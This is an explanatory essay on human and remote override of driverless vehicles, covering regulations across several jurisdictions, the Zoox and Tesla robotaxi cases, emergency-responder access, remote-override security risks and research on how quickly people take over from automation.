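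Manual controls also add less to an attacker's options in a robotaxi than in an airliner, because someone planning an attack can still buy or hire an ordinary car or lorry. Such vehicles can be used for mass murder, as in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people. Removing the steering wheel from robotaxis would therefore prevent few deliberate attacks today, though it would prevent more if nearly all other vehicles had lost theirs too.

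A more ordinary worry is that drunk or frightened passengers will use the controls. Some people hail a robotaxi because they have been drinking, and a working wheel would let them drive anyway. A passenger might also rest a foot on the brake by accident. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a brake pedal that overrides the automation as a potential safety risk for this reason. Sudden braking on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision.

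Locking the controls until the car has stopped would prevent most misuse, including accidental braking. It would not stop a drunk passenger from driving a stranded car away unless the car also checked who was at the wheel. Misuse is therefore a good argument against controls that work at any moment, but only a moderately good one against controls that unlock after a stop.

### US rules on cars without manual controls

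American policy has moved towards allowing cars without steering wheels, but it has not required manufacturers to remove them. Manufacturers certify that their new cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They do not need government approval before sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Many of these standards were written when every car had a driver, and some require equipment that only a driver would use.

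The first large change came on 30 March 2022, when NHTSA published a final rule on occupant protection. It adapted 13 crashworthiness standards, which cover how well a car protects people in a crash, to vehicles without manual controls. The rule kept the requirement for a brake pedal, which belongs to a separate group of standards meant to prevent crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the newer proposals deal with this second group.

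The 2022 rule also defined "manually operated driving controls". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) repeats the definition, which covers controls that an occupant can use for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of steering, speed or both. This would probably include a steering wheel kept for emergencies but not a stop button, which gives no sustained control.

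In March 2026, NHTSA then proposed dropping the requirement for a gear display in cars that have no manual controls. The display keeps drivers from choosing the wrong gear, and software does not need to read a dial to select one. Other proposals that spring covered windscreen wiping and defrosting and the tyre information placard.

The brake proposal followed on 26 June. It would remove the requirement for a brake pedal and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, again only in cars without manual controls. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances. Equipment on board would have to apply the brakes without depending on a command from outside, a sensible precaution against a lost radio link. NHTSA took no position on how a passenger should be able to make such a car stop. NHTSA (2026) later extended the public comment period by 30 days.

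Under all these proposals, a car that keeps manual controls must keep meeting every existing requirement. A manufacturer that wanted to fit a steering wheel for emergencies might have to keep the pedal, the gear display and the mirrors as well, while a competitor whose car had no wheel could leave them all out. The rules would make a backup wheel relatively more expensive, though they would not forbid it.

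None of the 2026 proposals had become final by late October, so the old standards still applied. Venable's newsletter lists vehicle lighting among the standards that NHTSA had already proposed to change, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, dated 30 July, lists lighting and mirrors only among the changes the agency intends to propose.

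#### Zoox

Until the rules change, a manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption. Zoox at first chose instead to certify, in July 2022, that its robotaxi met all the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025), an article on an investors' site, an inspection report in December 2024 found several apparent violations. The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstrations. Just Auto (2025) reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the standards.

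The commercial exemption came a year later and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. NHTSA (2026) excused Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and wipers, because it judged the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell any to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States.

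NHTSA's finding of equal safety is not a judgment of the driving software. In The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's equipment exceeds the performance the standards require, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The exemption is therefore not official evidence that Zoox's cars endanger others less than human drivers do. Shortly before the exemption, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke.

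#### Tesla's Cybercab

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2015 that society might ban human drivers. "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine," he said, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015). On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026), an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, there are more than 40 of the cars, and passengers have an emergency button that stops the car and connects them to an operator.

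Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, as Zoox had done with its own vehicle in 2022. NHTSA announced an investigation on 4 September, although the filing that Electrek quotes bears the date of the launch. The investigation covers about 1,000 cars and examines how Tesla concluded that they comply, in particular whether it decided that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver. The investigation concerns legal paperwork and equipment, and NHTSA did not allege that the Cybercab drives badly. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove the old requirements and may differ mainly over how quickly to do so.

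NHTSA gave Tesla until 30 October to answer. *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of vehicle engineering said the company hoped to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers before the end of 2026. If a privately owned Cybercab stopped in a traffic lane and its software would not restart, the owner could not drive it away and would have to rely on Tesla's staff or a tow truck to move it.

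## The case for a limited override held by passengers, operators or officials

If a Cybercab breaks down in a traffic lane, it urgently needs to be moved, and who steers it hardly matters. A middle view on override starts from this point and holds that nobody on board needs to be able to drive, but somebody must always be able to stop, redirect or move the vehicle.

These tasks are easier than driving. A blind passenger can press a stop button, and moving a stationary car at walking pace is far easier than taking over at 65 miles an hour. But a limited override doesn't let anyone steer around a hazard at speed when the software has misjudged it. Supporters accept this because they doubt that a passenger who was not watching the road could do so anyway.

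The European Union wrote a version of this view into its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a predefined area and lorries that run between depots. An operator on board may ask the vehicle to stop, approve a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, or order it to move a short distance at up to 6 km/h to a better place. A remote operator may do the same but may not drive. The ADS does all the steering and braking.

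### The passenger's request to stop

A stop button usually sends a request to the ADS, which signals, slows down and looks for a place to pull over. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second) needs about 14 seconds and 210 metres to stop if it slows gently, at 2 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² shortens the distance to about 84 metres but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research in which 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies testing automated vehicles in California must now report braking harder than 5 m/s² on faster roads if it lasts at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s.

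The more serious weakness is that the software that has just failed may also have to carry out the request. Elliot Slade could have pressed a button when his Waymo entered the roadworks in May 2026, and stopping would have been better than speeding up. But a car that had not recognised the construction zone might have stopped in the path of a works lorry. A button wired to a separate braking system would work even if the ADS had stopped working, although it would stop the car wherever it was. A manufacturer could fit both kinds, with the direct brake as the backup.

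An automated vehicle should sometimes stay where it is until a human allows it to move. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. A stop button would have helped only if someone on board had understood within seconds that she was under the car. A better safeguard for such a case is to prohibit a vehicle that has hit a person from moving until a human has checked around and beneath it. The human can then override the software by withholding permission, which doesn't require quick reactions.

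### Remote assistance in ordinary operation

In a 2024 article, Waymo described its remote assistance, which it calls "fleet response". When a car meets something ambiguous, such as a row of cones, it sends a question to a human assistant, perhaps about which lanes are closed. The assistant sees live pictures from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The software continues to control the car while it waits for the answer, which it treats as one more input and may not follow.

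A car that does not detect its own mistake will not request help, so remote assistants also need some power to act without a request. In California, besides advising the vehicle and giving it new goals, they must be able to immobilise it, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews.

Even so, remote assistants cannot prevent most sudden crashes. If the pictures take a quarter of a second to arrive, the assistant needs two seconds to understand them and the command takes another quarter of a second to return, a car moving at 30 miles an hour travels about 34 metres before the command reaches it. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.AI, another robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly reports that it crashed within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. A diagnostic check had wrongly flagged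 a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. Because the software then switched itself off instead of making a controlled stop, nobody at a distance had time to help.

Staffing depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

assistants busy on average = requests per hour × hours per request

In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If, hypothetically, each car asked for help once an hour and each answer took a minute, an average of 50 assistants would be busy. If every car asked twice an hour, the work would require 100 assistants and the queue would grow until demand fell, as happened to Waymo's staff in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. A ratio that works well on an ordinary day may therefore be too low in an emergency that affects the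 whole city.

California requires remote staff to hold a driving licence. Remote operators must have held one for three years and have no negligent-driving points. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies may employ remote staff abroad. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit. France requires a licence for the category of vehicle concerned. According to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, France also separates the operator, who intervenes, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures.

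### First responders and stranded vehicles

A firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking the entrance to a burning building first has to find out whether its automated driving system is on. She can then call the company on a dedicated line or speak through a device on the vehicle. Since 1 July 2026, California has required remote staff to answer both within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what is happening around the vehicle. That person can immobilise the vehicle, and then remote staff or the firefighter may be able to move it. If neither can, somebody has to call a tow truck.

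The manufacturer must give emergency services a plan that covers each of these steps, with pictures of the vehicle and instructions for disconnecting its power. The plan must also explain how to immobilise the vehicle "when equipped with an override system", a phrase from the California State Assembly that implies some vehicles may not have one. An officer cannot drive a Cybercab away, so the plan for one would have to rely on remote staff, a portable controller or towing.

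Emergency services wanted this power, but some now complain about how often they have to use it. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing in the city in March 2026 that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo, according to Futurism, which cited SFGate. During the blackout, officers had to help clear robotaxis from at least four junctions by calling the company or a tow truck, and in some cases by moving the cars themselves. One member of Carroll's staff spent nearly an hour on hold.

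Sam Cooper, Waymo's incident response specialist, said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders through an online course. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, replied that Waymo still expected emergency crews to do roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better for it. Waymo told SFGate that first responders had asked for a way to disengage the cars and move them. The company said it did not want this to become the default and would rather have its cars leave the lane by themselves.

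Firefighters can reasonably want the power to move a car and still resent having to use it. The dispute is over who should move a car when it cannot move itself. The day before the hearing, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and the ambulance had to reverse and take another street. A crew in that position has no time to get out and follow a procedure, however well Waymo has trained them. Roadside staff employed by the company would spare the police routine cases, but they would also take time to arrive.

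San Francisco's transport authority had raised the problem in January 2023, citing emergency calls about robotaxis that blocked lanes for anything from minutes to hours. The DMV knew of such incidents only from social media and the press. Its new rules require companies to report each time a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long it was stuck, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. But the rules count a car as immobilised only if somebody must retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely, so a car that stands in a junction for half an hour and then continues on a remote assistant's advice may not be reported.

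NHTSA has also begun to consider the matter. In July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The agency's list of possible chapters, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, includes emergency responders, remote assistance and roadworks.

### Closing an area by electronic order

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials close an area to automated vehicles. The official sends the manufacturer a message that marks out the area (a "geofence"), and within two minutes the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

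California requires a company to answer a call within thirty seconds and instruct its fleet within two minutes. A company can meet both limits while one of its cars is still blocking the street. The car may also be unable to follow an order to leave if fire hoses or abandoned cars block the exits.

The method works best before vehicles reach the danger, for example to keep several hundred robotaxis out of an evacuation zone. Each vehicle must both receive the order and locate itself accurately enough to determine whether it is inside the boundary. A car that has lost satellite navigation may still be able to do so by comparing its surroundings with a stored map, but one with a false position could drive into the closed area.

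The DMV also has a slower form of control over whole fleets. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now reduce the number of vehicles, restrict their hours, areas or types of road, or require a person on board. Its freeway ban on Waymo in November was one such restriction. Because a regulator needs days or weeks to gather evidence for an order like this, the order prevents later incidents but doesn't help the car already in the roadworks.

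### UN rules on override

The UN rules of June 2026 leave most of these forms of override undefined. Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A British paper on GlobalAutoRegs explains that remote termination disables automated driving features until somebody withdraws the order. The vehicle then has to reach a mitigated (minimal) risk condition.

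The text also mentions "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". Its drafters could not agree on how to define these terms, but a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats them as equivalent. Both amount to remote assistance with tactical decisions, such as whether to pass an obstacle.

In May, the drafting group published a list on GlobalAutoRegs of subjects that the first version does not address, including remote assistance and connectivity. The British paper suggests that a later version might specify how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive. For now, manufacturers apparently have to handle a broken link under the general rules on failures and in the safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough to approve.

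The rules distinguish features that need a standby driver from those that do not. Even in a car with manual controls, a person's request to take over is not always granted. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council complained that the rules could be read as requiring the ADS to begin a handover whenever the user asked. In September they proposed an amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, for features that need no standby driver. The ADS would begin the handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. This could stop a drowsy passenger from taking over, but it would also make human control depend on the software's assessment of whether the person is fit to drive.

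When a vehicle leaves the conditions it was built for, both kinds of feature must aim for a safe stopping place that complies with traffic rules, according to draft SAE International guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under China's new mandatory standard, GlobalAutoRegs reports, a Level 3 car whose standby driver does not respond must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

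None of the UN provisions was binding by the end of 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The companion Global Technical Regulation No. 26 imposes even less. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start a process to incorporate all or part of it, but may decline by notifying the forum in writing and giving a reason. The regulation also has to fit legal systems that don't use American self-certification. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that European authorities test and approve vehicles before sale. A second drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

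### National laws and the code for ships

Germany has the most precise rules on remote override. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate it at any time. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If it cannot go on without breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, the procedure is as follows:

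1. The vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.
4. The vehicle checks any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

Step 4 lets the software reject the human's instruction, which is unusual for an override. The supervisor sees the scene only through the vehicle's sensors, so this check is sensible when the sensors are right. If the software misclassifies a plastic bag as a child, it will reject a safe instruction and someone will have to retrieve the vehicle in person.

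The German law also requires the vehicle to have a stable radio link, protected against intrusion, and to enter a minimal risk condition if the link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to it. Loss of satellite positioning is covered only by a general duty to stop safely when a technical fault impairs the autonomous driving function or the vehicle reaches the limits of its system.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility and leaves most technical detail to later regulations. For a journey with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. If the vehicle has a "user-in-charge", it may require that person to take over, but it must give them enough time and deal safely with a failure to respond. The Act also provides for police powers to stop, direct and seize automated vehicles. It does not specify a passenger stop button or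 a maximum time for answering the police. It also requires traffic authorities to supply digital information about traffic restrictions. An operator's software could therefore receive notice of a planned closure without a special message.

A 2025 Texas law, which took practical effect in 2026, requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. A company must declare that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It must also give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact its staff, check whether the ADS is on and remove a vehicle from the road. The state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new requirements to cases in which robotaxis had blocked first responders. The plan resembles the one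 California requires, but Texas law leaves more of the detail to the company.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026, with a mandatory code to take effect in January 2032. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 on the main principle that every autonomous ship must have a human master, who need not always be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The draft code adds a "fallback state", which the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its planned limits. Losing the link to the remote control centre is an obvious reason to enter it. A large ship that stops its engines will drift, so the fallback state may have to involve holding position or continuing slowly.

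### Remote override as a route for attack

The main objection to remote override is that anyone who can stop or redirect a vehicle from a distance can misuse that power, and an intruder may gain the same power over every car the control room can reach.

In August 2023 somebody in north-west Poland broadcast the radio signal that orders trains to make an emergency stop, and halted more than 20 of them. The signal was a sequence of three tones on an analogue channel, and the trains could not check who had sent it. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed within hours. The designers had made it easy to stop trains because they regarded stopping as the safe response, but this also let an outsider with cheap equipment disrupt rail services across a region.

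Attackers can do worse to a road vehicle than force it to stop. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system's mobile connection. They cut its power on a motorway and, at low speed, disabled its brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Having an ordinary driver and a full set of controls was not enough to protect the Jeep.

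Defenders of remote override can reply that robotaxis would still need a network connection for bookings and software updates if the override were removed. An attacker who could use that connection to install malicious software would not need the stop command. This argument is good for fleets that are already online, but weaker for a private car or tractor that could otherwise work offline.

Engineers can also limit what an intruder could do with a stolen password. A vehicle can require a cryptographic signature on every command, which the Polish trains could not do, and it can refuse dangerous manoeuvres, as it must under German law. A company can cap how many vehicles one employee can stop per minute. With a cap of 20, an intruder would need two and a half hours to halt 3,000 cars, long enough for somebody to notice. But the same cap would delay the company if it needed to stop the whole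 fleet because of a dangerous fault. Requiring a second person to approve any order to the whole fleet would be a better compromise, provided two authorised people are always on duty.

Controls on the vehicle itself are harder to abuse on a large scale because somebody has to walk up to each vehicle, though abuse is still possible. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised a number of robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An override for first responders therefore needs some form of authentication, although a firefighter cannot be expected to find the right key in a smoke-filled street. Remote staff could unlock the car instead, but only while the network is working.

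#### Consumer Watchdog's cut-off switch

*Kill Switch* (2019), a report by the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog, proposed a physical switch that would let a person in a car disconnect it from the internet and other wide-area networks. The group estimated that the switch would cost about 50 cents a vehicle. It also wanted manufacturers to isolate the brakes, steering and engine from any connected system in future designs. The report was written with the help of anonymous engineers from the industry. In its hypothetical scenario, a rush-hour attack on a whole fleet killed about 3,000 people.

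Software cannot reverse the switch, so an intruder who controls the car's computer still cannot reconnect the modem. The switch would have ended the intrusion into the Jeep, as long as the driver had realised what was happening. But it cannot remove malicious code already in the car, which could wait for a set time and then act without any connection. Isolating the brakes and steering would protect against more attacks, since it would not depend on a driver noticing anything, but it is much harder to do in a car whose software controls both and needs regular updates.

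The switch suits a private car with a steering wheel, whose driver can cut the connection and drive on. In a robotaxi, it would also cut off remote assistance, the emergency voice line and any order to leave a closed area, and a German vehicle would have to stop as soon as its link broke. An empty car has nobody to operate the switch. The switch would not protect any vehicle against jamming or spoofing, because satellite signals reach the receiver directly rather than through the modem.

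#### Loss of the network

A remote override also fails when the mobile network fails, even without an attack. Under the German approach, a vehicle stops when it loses the link, so it cannot drive on beyond its supervisor's reach. But a network failure then stops every affected vehicle, and the supervisors cannot approve a manoeuvre to clear the road.

A vehicle could instead finish its trip, or drive to a car park chosen in advance, if its sensors and software were working normally. It would travel unsupervised for some minutes, which is a modest risk for a car that can handle the route unaided but a much larger one for a car that regularly needs help. A regulator could therefore allow a vehicle to continue only on roads where it has rarely needed help. Vehicles that still got stuck would need an override that works without a network, such as a key or portable controller held by the police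 and the company's roadside crews. The number of crews would determine how quickly the road could reopen.

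## Whether people can take over in time

All three views on override depend on how well people can take over when the automation fails. Psychologists studied this question long before anyone sold automated cars, first in factories and cockpits and later in driving simulators.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

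Manual skill fades without use, especially the judgment of when and how hard to act. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overcorrects, so that the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has only watched the machine for a long time may be no better than a novice. When the output starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. He usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual and fewer other things to do.

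Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Drivers build up similar knowledge as they drive, such as which lorry has been drifting between lanes, but a person who has just looked up from a newspaper has none of it.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 suggests that drivers have the same difficulty. A Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that the driver must supervise, when it hit a lorry trailer crossing the highway. Neither the car nor the driver braked. Banks, Shaw and Large report in *Keeping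 the Driver in the Loop* that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. They object to the official emphasis on human error because it ignores how a system that works well most of the time encourages people to stop watching.

As automation becomes more reliable, drivers get less practice at taking over. If a woman drives 12,000 miles a year and her car needs her help once every 1,000 miles, she takes over about once a month. If engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, she takes over about once in eight years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Airlines can pay for that training, but few private motorists would.

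### Takeover times in experiments

Bainbridge drew mainly on process plants, where an operator may have several minutes to think, but drivers often have only seconds. In a typical experiment, a volunteer reads or plays a game in a driving simulator while the automation drives. Then the car sounds an alert, or a broken-down vehicle appears ahead, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

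*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It collected 520 average take-over times, one for each group or set-up, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

At 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour), a takeover of 2.7 seconds covers

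30 m/s × 2.7 s = 81 metres

The car may cover those 81 metres safely if the automation keeps driving until the person takes over. If the automation has failed abruptly, nobody is in control for the whole distance, and the driver is only starting to brake at the end of it. Firm braking at 5 m/s² takes another 90 metres, so the car stops after about 171 metres.

Zhang and colleagues also compared set-ups within the same experiment, which is a better way to isolate causes. The table gives their main results.

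| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at a screen or text without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound, against a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

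The results for closed eyes, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70.

Practice shortens takeover times, which is a reason to expect slower takeovers on real roads. Volunteers know that they are in an experiment and often take over several times in one session, whereas a car owner may go for years without a request. People who have more time to take over use it to check their mirrors or shift in their seat, so the overall average combines hurried and unhurried takeovers. In highly urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. The Pony.AI test car crashed within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down, so a driver who took over in 2.25 seconds would have had at most a quarter of a second to steer.

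An average is also the wrong figure for judging safety, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Zhang and colleagues decline to estimate crash risk or recommend a safe warning time, because some volunteers never responded and so are missing from the averages, and because only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Slow drivers matter even more when one cause affects a whole fleet. If 10,000 cars alert their drivers to take over at once and one driver in a hundred is too slow, 100 cars will have nobody driving them when the automation switches off.

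#### Takeovers without time pressure

Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, for example before leaving a motorway. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took back control when the car asked them to, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Those who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. Banks and colleagues give the full range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

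Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared simulator results with 12 drivers in a Tesla on two English motorways, all of whom were free to wait until they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, and the longest times were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds. (Both papers had 26 people in the simulator and report almost the same extremes, so they probably describe the same sessions and should not count as separate evidence.)

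The faster times on a real road are encouraging, but the conditions favoured quick responses. The motorway drivers had extra training for insurance purposes, and a safety driver sat beside them. The car also prompted them to switch between manual and automated driving every 30 to 45 seconds, so they had little chance to become bored.

The University of Southampton's summary of this research, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), reports that the team wants designers to plan for the whole range of drivers as well as the average. Other experiments suggest a minimum warning time. Banks and colleagues cite one that gave drivers 4, 6 or 8 seconds of warning. Drivers given 8 seconds did about as well as people who had been driving by hand. They also cite a recommendation of 7 seconds from another experiment. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping,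 requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver in ordinary cases before it begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds is ample for the typical volunteer but would have been too short for the slowest driver on the motorway, so the car still needs to be able to stop without help.

People who are paid to watch can be much faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's average of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, across 272 failures on public roads. But they get distracted too. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at a phone until about one second before the impact.

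All these experiments took place before manufacturers sold Level 3 cars to the public. Months of real use might make owners more practised or more complacent.

### Touching the controls, understanding the scene and driving well

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, which may be before the driver knows what the problem is. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who had little warning or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. A low average takeover time can therefore indicate a hazardous situation.

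In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how people drove after automation switched off. Volunteers in a simulator at the University of Leeds travelled along a three-lane motorway at about 70 miles an hour. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes, so people could learn to expect it. On another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. After each switch-off, the driver steered for a minute.

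For the first ten seconds after taking over, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made a burst of exaggerated ones, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers who had lost the automation because they were looking away kept looking around erratically for up to 40 seconds, while those who expected the change watched the road more steadily.

At 30 metres a second, a car travels 1,050 to 1,200 metres in 35 to 40 seconds. The drivers were not out of control over that distance. The curves were gentle, so they may have had little need to steer at first, and their later wobbles within the lane were mostly small. The sample was also modest, with results for 37 drivers, although the paper's counts of participants and missing data do not add up to that number. Still, the experiment shows that people can be holding the wheel and driving worse than usual for half a minute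 or more. If the automation disengaged because of a hazard just ahead, they would meet the hazard during that time.

It is harder to measure how long a person takes to understand what is happening than how long they take to steer, because no sensor records the moment of understanding. Accident investigations provide better evidence, and the most detailed ones are in aviation.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

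Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Some hours later, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and an alarm sounded. One of the co-pilots said "I have the controls" about a second and a half later, which would count as an excellent takeover time in a driving experiment.

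He had also begun to pull the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing lift. Nothing on the cockpit displays explained why the autopilot had disconnected. One message showed a maximum speed, which could suggest that the aircraft was flying too fast, when the danger was flying too slowly. The co-pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft fell into the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

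The blocked probes recovered within about a minute. The aircraft had been flying normally when the autopilot disconnected, and it would probably have stayed in the air if the crew had left its pitch and thrust roughly as they were. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had training in flying by hand at high altitude. Much as in Bainbridge's account, an unpractised person took over at an unusually difficult moment and could not tell the original fault from the effects of his own actions.

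In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation kept acting wrongly instead of handing control to the pilots. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that it was too high. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before passing control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

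After that crash, Boeing reminded airlines that two switches would cut off the motor that MCAS used. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches in March 2019. They then had to raise the nose with a hand-turned wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made it too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

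Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the fault and react within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

Having an override is different from being able to use it. This distinction mostly resolves the conflict between Air France 447, which seems to be a reason to leave less to people, and the 737 MAX crashes, which seem to be a reason to always give them the last word. The Air France pilots had full control of a flyable aircraft but did not understand its state. The Lion Air pilots had a pair of switches that would have saved them, but nobody had told them about the software that the switches would disable. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the switches and used them, but lacked the strength and time to regain control.

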